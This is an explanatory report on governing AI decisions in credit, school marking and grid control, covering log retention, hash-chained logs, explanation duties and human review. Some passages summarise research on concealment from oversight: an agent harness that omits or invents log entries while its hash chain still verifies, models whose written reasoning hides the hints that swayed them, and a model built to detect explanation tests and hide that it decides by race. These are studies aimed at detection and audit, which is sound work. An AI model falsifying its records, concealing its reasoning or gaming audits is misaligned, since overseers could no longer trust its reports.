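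Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would often be too short, because an essay from November can count towards a grade that a pupil receives in August, and the bank waits a year to see whether a borrower defaults. An "appropriate" period should be longer in both cases, but an institution that wants to save money may keep its logs for only the minimum.

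The duty is also limited to logs under an organisation's control. If the essay marker runs entirely on the vendor's servers, the school may have no logs to keep and will depend on the vendor's.

Under a special provision of the Act, financial institutions keep the technical documentation and logs as part of the records that EU financial services law already requires, so they don't need a second archive. The Act does not specify whether the six-month minimum still applies where the financial rules set no period for a particular log, so a cautious bank would keep such logs for at least six months.

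### Existing record-keeping duties

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, the information it used to evaluate it and the notice of its decision for 25 months after notifying the applicant. A lender that decides automatically needs to keep only the data it entered into the system. The regulation does not mention model versions, so a lender could keep every input and still be unable to recreate a score. Applicants generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that deletes its records after 25 months may have little evidence to defend itself if it is sued in the fourth year.

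Securities firms must keep many records for longer. *CCO Quick Reference*, an unofficial guide for compliance officers, applies the existing rules to AI agents and lists retention periods of three years for customer communications and six for a firm's core books and records. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has let brokers store electronic records in a system that can recreate the original record if someone alters or deletes it. Previously, they had to use storage that prevented anyone from altering the records.

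American grid operators keep evidence to show auditors that they comply with NERC's reliability standards. The cybersecurity standards generally require them to keep this evidence for three years, but security event logs for only 90 days. In *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, Schlottmann, who works for NAES, a seller of compliance services to power companies, recommends keeping an inventory entry for each AI tool, records of changes and access, test results, version history and the procedures for relying on the output. Most of these records describe the tool rather than a particular use of it. For tools that help with compliance checks, Schlottmann also recommends recording the data the tool examined, its output and the human review that followed. An operator would need the same details to reconstruct one use of the switching adviser.

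The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) is the main US federal law on student records. Schools must let parents inspect their child's education records within 45 days of a request, and this right passes to students when they turn 18 or enter college. An education record is one that relates directly to a student and is maintained by the school or someone acting for it, so the essay marker's logs probably count if they identify pupils. FERPA leaves general retention periods to state and local rules, but a school may not destroy a record while a request to inspect it is pending.

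UK data protection law gives pupils a right to copies of their personal data, including a marker's comments but not their own exam answers. A school that keeps full logs should expect parents to read the software's draft comments, including those the teacher deleted.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Long retention is of little use if someone can edit the records unnoticed. A common protection uses a hash function, which turns any record into a short code, called a hash, that changes if the record changes. Each log entry stores a hash of the previous hash and the new record together, so every hash depends on all the entries before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

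A toy hash function shows the principle:

hash = last three digits of (7 × previous hash + new record)

Suppose the log contains three credit scores and starts from a hash of 0. Someone later changes the second score from 548 to 648 to make a refused applicant look acceptable.

| Entry | Original score | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612 | 612 | 612 |
| 2 | 548 | 832 | **932** |
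| 3 | 701 | 525 | **225** |

The recalculated hashes no longer match the stored ones from the second entry onwards. With this toy function, a forger could easily find another record that gives the same hash. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make this infeasible.

A forger who controls the whole log can still change an entry and replace every later hash, so the bank should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor or a time-stamping service. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a similar log for a biosecurity tool, points out that cutting off the last entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The bank should therefore give the outside party the number of entries too.

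### True and complete entries

A hash chain can show only that nobody has changed the entries since the outsider received the hash. The entries may have been false or incomplete from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents. An agent's "harness" is the software that runs the model, calls its tools and writes the log. The researchers made one harness leave out or invent an entry in each of 28 runs, and its hash chain passed verification every time.

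Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted tool calls that the model had attempted.

Careful reading catches only some false records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs. Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the alterations and a human panel detected 37%. Another model detected 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the clean logs. Comparing each log with a second one kept outside the harness worked much better. In a later test, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. The researchers made the alterations themselves, in logs of coding tasks, so detection rates at a bank may differ.

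The case for a second log holds regardless of the rates. Zhao proves that records written only by the party under audit can never establish that all its actions followed a policy, because that party could have left out a forbidden action and every signature would still verify.

Institutions often already have a second record of an AI agent's actions. A bank's payment system records each refund regardless of what the agent logs, and a control room's software records each switch operation. Staff can compare the two sets of records to look for refunds the agent did not log and logged refunds that never happened.

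### Why rerunning a language model may give a different answer

A bank can rerun the credit model to reproduce an old result instead of logging it, provided the bank has kept the model version and the input. Rerunning a language model on a vendor's servers may not reproduce the original result, even with randomness turned off.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the main reason. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. If two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny difference in the total can decide between them, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

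In the lab's September 2025 test, an open model answered the same question 1,000 times with randomness off and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab's fix made all 1,000 answers identical but raised the running time in a speed test from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

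*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites more encouraging results. In some work, more than 98% of tokens matched on a rerun with fixed settings, and in other work, the output repeated exactly on fixed hardware. But even if only one token in fifty differs, that token could be a student's mark.

A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can therefore pay to make its outputs repeatable. A customer of a hosted model often cannot record all the settings. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), which tested several hosted models on 1 September 2026, lists their default settings for choosing words as unknown because the providers did not disclose them. One provider identified its model only as "mistral-large-latest", which does not reveal the version. Vendors also withdraw old models, after which nobody outside the company can rerun them. For hosted models, the institution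 should store the exact output when the model produces it.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can omit what actually influenced the answer, so an institution that files it as the explanation for a decision may be keeping an incomplete record.

To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers slip a hint into a question. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that earlier tests found rates of acknowledgement as low as 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young then tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the hint appealed to the models' tendency to agree with the user, they acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. This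 matters in a bank, where a loan officer might add "this one looks fine to me" to a request.

A model's written reasoning is arguably more trustworthy on hard tasks, because if the model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, the relevant information has to appear somewhere in the text. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Google DeepMind's safety researchers (gdmalignment, 2026), accepts this argument but adds that it does not guarantee that people can understand the information. The argument also provides little assurance about a routine loan application, which a model may not need to reason about at length.

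An auditor can still use the model's written reasoning as a lead. If it mentions an applicant's neighbourhood, the bank has good reason to investigate, but the neighbourhood may have mattered even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. The bank can find out more by testing the model as it would for racial bias, with pairs of applications that differ only in the neighbourhood.

### How much to keep

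Full logs can conflict with privacy law. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary. An agent's log may contain a customer's whole correspondence, including details about other people. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework treats prompts, outputs and logs as new data that a bank may have to govern. Federal rules also forbid online services used by American children under 13 from keeping personal information indefinitely.

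One technical compromise is to encrypt the sensitive content and later destroy it or its key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that clears old encrypted content. The hash chain can still be verified because the hashes cover short codes computed from the content, not the encrypted content itself. The log is still not anonymous, because it keeps the fact and outcome of each decision. Someone could also recover a simple item, such as a mark out of 20, by computing the code for each of the 21 possible marks and matching it to the stored one, unless the system adds a secret random value to the item before computing its code.

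Storing logs is cheap. If an agent handles 10,000 cases a day and each log takes up 200 kilobytes, a year's logs come to about 730 gigabytes, which cost about $15 a month to store at a monthly rate of 2 cents per gigabyte. Securing the logs, searching them and removing other people's details before handing the logs over cost more.

Some institutions may prefer to keep fewer records because opponents in a lawsuit can demand them, and a stored warning that a model was failing looks bad if nobody acted on it. But an American company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records, and courts can penalise it if it doesn't. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered. This could affect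 the vendor of the switching adviser if a wrong sequence injures someone. The directive would not help a refused loan applicant because it does not cover purely financial losses.

A reasonable compromise is to keep full records for decisions with serious consequences, at least until the deadline for challenging them has passed, and much less for the rest. An American bank might keep its credit model's records for a little over five years. A school might keep the logs for marks that count towards a final grade until the last appeal is over, and delete the logs for ordinary homework at the end of the school year.

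## Giving reasons to the people affected and hearing their challenges

An applicant who is refused credit wants to know what counted against them, whether the bank got it right and what they could change. With good records, an auditor can recover every input to the credit score, but most of those inputs are of little use to the applicant.

A refused applicant needs a different explanation from an expert validator. The validator studies the whole model and can work from code, charts and long technical notes. The applicant needs a reason for one decision, and it has to be short, true of that case and specific enough to check. A lender might cite "two missed credit card payments in March", which the applicant can check against their statements and dispute if they paid on time. "Our model combines 400 inputs in a neural network" may be accurate, but it gives the applicant nothing about their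 own case to check.

### The American adverse action notice

A US lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, according to *§ 1002.9 Notifications* in the CFPB's Regulation B. If the lender refuses, the notice must either state the specific reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. The lender then has 30 days to answer a request. The duty also covers existing customers, for example when a lender closes a credit card account.

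The reasons must be the principal ones, and they must describe factors the lender actually used. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough, so the bank in the running example could not simply write "your score was too low". The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The official commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. If the lender refused the applicant automatically under a fixed rule, it must name the factor in that rule.

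The duty is otherwise modest. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding "too short". A notice could therefore list only "income" and "existing debts". The applicant can check whether the lender had the right figures, but does not learn how much more income would have been enough. The lender also has no duty to reconsider. An applicant who finds a mistake in their credit report can dispute it with the agency that compiled the report, and then apply again.

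### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. The first, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), concluded that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for an adverse decision. It also concluded that a lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence.

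The second dates from September 2023, and CFPB (2024) published it in the Federal Register. In it, the bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on its sample form if that item was not the real reason. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

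The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, points out that this was part of a mass withdrawal of 67 documents, not a judgement on their merits. The center is right that the core duty survives, because the circulars never imposed requirements of their own, and the statute, the regulation and the commentary still require specific and accurate reasons. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the April 2026 rule that removed the effects test made two other changes, to the rules on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes, neither of which concerns notices.

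The withdrawal did remove the bureau's examples, so a lender that rejects someone because of their profession but gives the reason as "insufficient projected income" now has a somewhat better chance of persuading a court that the reason is specific enough.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 with the same message as the 2022 circular. The two are so similar that the article may have confused them, and a lender should check with the bureau before relying on the article.

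### Refusals without reasons

The federal duty to give reasons covers credit but not renting a home or opening a bank account. For those decisions, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires landlords and banks to give a notice only if they used a report from a consumer reporting agency. They must name the agency and explain how to get a free copy of the file, but they need not say what in the file caused the refusal. The National Consumer Law Center adds that the Federal Reserve listed failures to give this notice among the most common consumer law violations in its 2022 bank examinations. It also notes that many courts do not let consumers sue over these failures.

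In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people for improperly freezing or closing accounts, largely on the basis of automated fraud detection. A bank has good reason not to tell a suspected fraudster which pattern triggered the freeze, but it can usually tell an innocent customer which documents would restore access and how long the check will take.

Colorado's new law will fill part of this gap. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account. The state has now adopted detailed rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). A short list of reasons complements the full data, because someone who receives 400 data items may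 spot a wrong address but cannot tell whether it affected the decision.

### GDPR Article 22 and two judgments on credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

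Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made these rights much more useful to borrowers. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided in December 2023, a bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how scoring worked, but treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the agency would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

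The same reasoning could apply outside credit. If teachers accept nearly every mark that the AI essay marker proposes, a court might treat the proposed mark as the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

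An answer such as "we would have accepted you with €3,000 less debt" is more helpful than the single word "debts", which would satisfy the American rule. But European applicants generally have to ask for an explanation of their own case, while American lenders must send the reasons, or an offer to provide them, without being asked.

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can automate most significant decisions without qualifying for one of the three exceptions, provided it does not rely on special category data. It must still tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention.

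### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, even when a human took part in making them. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

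A pupil could use Article 86 to ask how the essay marker affected a final grade, even if a teacher had carefully reviewed the mark. A mark for ordinary homework would probably not affect the pupil enough to qualify. A household that lost power could not use the article against the grid operator, because it excludes critical infrastructure. American pupils have weaker protection. FERPA lets parents ask a school to correct an inaccurate record, with a hearing if the school refuses, but not contest the judgement behind a grade.

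It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those do not start to apply until December 2027. A court might well decide that the right has no effect before then.

### How a Shapley attribution works

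If the model is complex, the bank first has to identify the principal factors in its decision. The most popular methods use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint effort among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to AI in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

The method compares the applicant with a baseline, such as a typical approved borrower. Suppose the applicant has a lower income and more debt than the baseline. If the bank gives the baseline borrower the applicant's income, the score falls by 10 points. If it changes only the debt, the score falls by 20. If it changes both, the score falls by 40, because the model treats high debt as more dangerous when income is low. The effects of income and debt overlap, so the method adds the factors in every possible order and averages the results:

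| Order | Points due to income | Points due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 10 | 30 |
| Debt first, then income | 20 | 20 |
| **Average** | **15** | **25** |

The two averages add up to the full 40 points. Separately, income accounts for 10 points and debt for 20, and the other 10 come from the interaction between them. The method splits those 10 equally, which brings income to 15 and debt to 25. The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the model shows that income and debt are equally responsible for an effect that neither has alone.

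With 20 factors, there are more than a million combinations to try, so software often estimates the averages from a sample or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model.

The result can mislead an applicant about what to change. Suppose this applicant's score was 28 points below the cut-off. Seeing 25 points attributed to debt, the applicant might conclude that paying it down to the baseline level would not be enough. But doing so would raise the score by 30 points, because only the 10-point effect of low income would remain. A bank that wants to tell people how to qualify should therefore rerun the model with changed inputs instead of relying on the attribution.

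### Another baseline, another reason

The choice of baseline can change the main reason. Suppose the bank compares the same applicant with borrowers who only just qualified, and who have almost as much debt but a clearly higher income. Changing income alone lowers the score by 12 points, changing debt alone lowers it by 4, and changing both lowers it by 20. The method assigns 14 points to income and 6 to debt. The applicant's main problem is now income, whereas it was debt in the comparison with a typical approved borrower, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

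American law permits this ambiguity. The commentary to Regulation B lets a lender compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants at or just above the passing score, or with the average among all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable. Two banks with identical models could lawfully send the same person different reasons. The comparison with applicants near the passing score seems better for most notices, because it shows what separated the applicant from approval.

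### When explanation methods disagree

Banks can also choose between explanation methods. LIME, a common alternative, makes many small changes to an applicant's data and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six methods on several datasets and found that they often disagreed about which factors mattered most, and sometimes about whether a factor raised or lowered the model's prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met such disagreements in their work, and tended to settle them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

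An institution can also manipulate an explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that decided real cases by race but switched to harmless factors when it detected the artificial data that explanation methods use for their tests. The explanations then mostly pointed to the harmless factors. A supervisor should therefore compare actual results by group before accepting a bank's explanations as evidence that it does not discriminate.

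Attributions can still be useful even though methods sometimes disagree. If three methods all rank debt first, the bank can be fairly confident in writing "debt", but if each ranks a different factor first, the bank does not know its principal reason and the notice may be inaccurate. According to a footnote in the 2022 circular, such explanations only approximate the model, and the lender must be able to validate the approximation. A bank can do this by building a test model whose true reasons it knows, then checking whether the method identifies them.

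### The case for simpler models

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that lenders should use models that people can read directly, rather than try to explain opaque ones. A scorecard, for example, might award 12 points for five years in the same job and deduct 20 for a recent missed payment. The lender can then explain a decision by showing how the points added up. A separate explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, the model would be unnecessary. Rudin also maintains that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on tabular data with meaningful variables. In a 2018 competition run by the credit scoring company FICO, Rudin's team entered a readable model that performed about as well as the best opaque ones.

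The usual reply is that simpler models can be less accurate. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster and colleagues, 2022) found that a more complex method predicted defaults on American mortgages better than a conventional one, though the improvement was small. Small improvements can still be valuable. If a bank lends $1 billion a year and loses 60% of each defaulted loan, lowering the default rate from 4.0% to 3.8% saves $1.2 million. Some reliable applicants also gain, because a less accurate model would have refused them. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess) uses a theoretical model to show that limiting lenders to fully transparent algorithms can be inefficient, and that regulators may do better to target specific harms such as racial disparities.

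In consumer credit, Rudin has the stronger practical case. A lender can build a scorecard first and measure how much a more complex model improves on it. If the gain is too small to distinguish from chance, it does not justify giving applicants less reliable reasons. The lender must still choose a baseline, since both of Regulation B's methods also work with scorecards.

No scorecard can mark an essay well, so a school cannot use one in place of a language model. The comments a language model writes are weak evidence of how it arrived at the mark. A school can instead ask for a separate mark on each criterion, with the passages that support it, so that pupils can check each mark against their essay.

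### Houston's teachers and the secret score

Houston's school district rated its teachers with software called EVAAS, which compared pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier tests and attributed the difference to the teacher. The district used the scores in dismissal decisions and wanted most teachers rated ineffective to leave. The vendor, SAS, kept the code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores itself or hire anyone to do so.

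A teacher who suspected an error had no way to prove it or get it corrected. The district explained that changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change every other teacher's score.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected most of their claims, including one that the scores were too irrational to use, but let their claim about fair procedure go to trial. A public employer must give a teacher facing dismissal a meaningful chance to contest the grounds, and these teachers could not find out whether their scores were calculated correctly. The judge added that SAS could keep its trade secrets, because the remedy would be to end the district's policy.

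The two sides settled that October, before trial. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The case therefore produced no final ruling that secret scores are unlawful. The claim also rested on constitutional duties that bind public bodies, so a private school or bank would not face the same one.

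### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams. Ofqual asked schools for two things in each subject: the grade that each pupil would probably have achieved, and a ranking of the pupils. It feared that teachers' grades would be too generous, so it used a statistical formula to standardise them:

1. It took the school's results in the subject over recent years, usually 2017 to 2019.
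2. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. It gave out the resulting grades in order of the school's ranking.

Suppose a school had 20 history pupils, and its past results were 10% As, 30% Bs, 40% Cs and 20% Ds. Without an adjustment, the top two pupils would get an A and the next six a B, so the pupil in third place would get a B however good she was. For small classes, where past results are a poor guide, the formula relied partly or wholly on the teachers' grades. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of top A-level grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

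On 13 August, A-level pupils learned their results. The formula had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2%. Many pupils lost university places.

Unlike SAS, Ofqual published its method, in a report of more than 300 pages. An expert could follow it, but it gave pupils little they could use. Ofqual lowered many grades because earlier pupils at the same school had done worse, which no pupil could correct or improve. Appeals did not help much, because only schools could make them, mainly on the grounds of wrong data or unrepresentative past results. Pupils could not challenge their place in the ranking. The government promised that good mock exam results would also count as grounds, but Ofqual withdrew its rules for such appeals within hours of publishing them.

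On 17 August, after protests and threats of legal action, the government and Ofqual backed down and gave each pupil the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from 25% in 2019 to about 38%, so Ofqual had been right to expect generous grading by teachers. Its formula kept the national distribution fairly stable but could not justify individual grades. Better explanations would not have resolved the pupils' complaint, which was about the criterion itself.

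### Ofgem's practice on explainability

British energy companies received new advice on explanations in May 2026. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) includes an additional "Practice 5" on transparency and explainability, which Ofgem developed after workshops with the industry early that year. It asks organisations to:

- make named teams and people accountable for monitoring, validating and interpreting AI results
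- consider explainability from design to decommissioning
- keep records of the basis for AI decisions, detailed enough for review where necessary
- let users escalate decisions that look wrong, biased or opaque
- give people meaningful and easily understood information about the use of AI

Appendix 6 distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency means disclosing how and where a company uses AI, while explainability means communicating how an outcome was reached, in terms that suit the audience. Companies need not publish their code or data, but the people affected should be able to understand an output and challenge it where necessary.

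Ofgem is particularly concerned about what suppliers can infer from detailed meter readings, such as when residents are at home or how well off they are. These inferences could, without a household's knowledge, affect the tariffs it is offered. Where AI materially affects a customer, the supplier could set out the main factors behind the decision. For grid management, Ofgem refers to a duty to be transparent about adjustments and says AI's influence must be explainable in proportion to the risk.

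The switching adviser's most urgent explanation is for the engineer, who may have only a minute to read it. It could list the sensor readings that locate the fault, the lines the proposed sequence would load most heavily and the next-best alternative. A customer who complains about a long power cut needs a different explanation, perhaps that the operator restored a hospital first.

Practice 5 is much less definite than the American notice. It sets no deadline or minimum content, and the word "proportionate" leaves each company to decide how much to explain. This flexibility suits a sector whose uses of AI range from battery control to customer service. It is less suitable for decisions about individual households, such as whether to demand a deposit. For those, a supplier could easily follow the American model and send up to four specific reasons. Ofgem's guidance does not require this, but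 a supplier that could not explain such a decision might struggle to show that it had treated customers fairly, as its licence requires.

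## Human review and limits on what AI may do alone

A refused applicant gets an explanation only after the refusal, but a human reviewer can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, given enough time and knowledge to spot the error. An institution therefore has to decide which outputs a person must approve, what the system may do alone, and how to check whether its reviewers catch errors.

### From advice to monitored autonomy

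| Level of oversight | What the person does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Makes the decision, using the output as one source among several | An engineer reads a demand forecast before ordering reserve power | The person may lean on the advice more than anyone intended |
| Approval before action (human-in-the-loop) | Accepts or rejects each output before it takes effect | A teacher confirms each proposed mark | Approval can become a habit |
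| Monitored autonomy (human-on-the-loop) | Watches the system act and can step in | A supervisor watches an agent refund card fees | The damage may come before the person notices |

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework describes human-on-the-loop oversight as active monitoring with the "authority and practical ability to intervene". A supervisor who reads a weekly list of refunds does not meet that description, because the refunds have already been paid.

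The framework suggests that a bank may set the level of human review according to a use's consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume. Speed also matters, and these factors often conflict. Serious or irreversible consequences are a reason to require human approval, but high speed and volume make approval impractical. A payment to a fraudster abroad, for example, takes seconds and is very hard to recover.

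A bank can limit what an AI agent may do alone instead of hiring more reviewers. For example, it might let the agent refund up to $50 without approval. The total would still be unlimited, so 2,000 wrong refunds of $50 overnight would cost $100,000. A second cap of $5,000 a day would stop the agent after 100 such refunds. The bank could also hold payments to new recipients for an hour, so that they can be cancelled during that time. The payment system should enforce these limits, because an agent can misinterpret limits that are only written in its instructions.

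*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes a stricter rule for loans. It rates AI loan approval as high-risk and leaves the final decision to a loan officer or risk manager, who can also pause the system. That would rule out the credit model's automatic refusals. Whether it would improve lending depends on how good the reviewers are.

### What the EU AI Act requires of systems and staff

Once the Act's high-risk duties start, providers will have to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

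- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

A safe halt can be hard to design. If the grid operator let the switching adviser control the switches itself, an engineer who stopped it between two steps might leave a line overloaded. The vendor would have to make the system return the switches to a safe position before stopping.

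The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weak because it only requires that overseers can remain aware of the problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the Act for concentrating on providers when the design and setting of the work also cause over-reliance. For example, a vendor can warn teachers about automation bias, but only the school can change how many essays they must check and how much time they have.

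The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For the essay marker, that suggests a teacher who knows the subject, has learned where the marker tends to make mistakes and may change any mark. The article sets no minimum training or time per decision, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

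Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

Compliance with human oversight rules is difficult to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which take little effort but may show little, with experiments that test whether oversight works. A school could truthfully tick every box for training and authority while its teachers missed most of the AI's marking errors, so even a small experiment is better evidence.

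### Advice in a grid control room

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. Its survey and interviews showed that some control rooms already used AI, so NERC did not argue about whether they should. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC gave operators questions to ask about a tool, such as whether it is being used for what it was trained to do. Software trained to predict solar output, for example, cannot be relied on to predict wind output.

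NERC based its main warning on earlier technologies, which often failed at first because their designers paid too little attention to how people would work with them. It rejected the view of "humans as hazards" to be kept out of a good system. It also expected AI to free some of an operator's attention, unless new distractions and constant task switching used it up.

NERC does not appear to have published a successor, but grid operators and laboratories are working on AI tools without one. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how such tools could give the Texas grid operator's staff real-time recommendations. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) presents a US national laboratory's AI tool for control-room alarms.

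*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool used by the Dutch grid operator TenneT, as one of the first AI advisers in a real control room. The tool offers several plans for relieving congested lines, and the control room's operators keep full control over which one to use. Having several plans also helps with oversight, because operators can compare them. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10–20%.

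Some grid events happen too fast for a person to approve the response. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports cases in which more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load left the grid within seconds. Automatic equipment has to respond, and people control it by choosing its settings beforehand. AI advice is useful for slower problems, such as restoring supply after a fault.

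Suppose a line fails at 6 pm. The switching adviser proposes moving 30 megawatts of demand to a neighbouring line, which already carries 50 and has a limit of 90. The engineer has about five minutes to find out:

1. **Is the adviser's picture of the network current?** A repair crew may be working on a line that the software shows only as switched off.
2. **How heavily will each line be loaded, and for how long?** The neighbouring line would carry 80 megawatts now, but if evening demand on it rises by another 15, it will exceed its limit.
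3. **What happens if something else fails next?**
4. **Can the engineer undo each step, and how fast?**
5. **Did the vendor test the adviser on faults like this one?**

Nobody can redo the calculations in five minutes, so the adviser has to show the assumptions behind them, including its demand forecast for the evening. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a research review, argues that operators need the assumptions and the calculation steps as well as the recommendation. It also describes a growing number of tools in which a language model passes the calculation to conventional power-system software. With such a tool, the engineer has good reason to trust the arithmetic behind the 80 megawatts, though the model may have given the software the wrong inputs.

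If the engineer cannot answer the first question, the safest choice is to reject the proposal and follow the usual procedure. For the same reason, the adviser should treat silence as a refusal, even after the time to object has passed.

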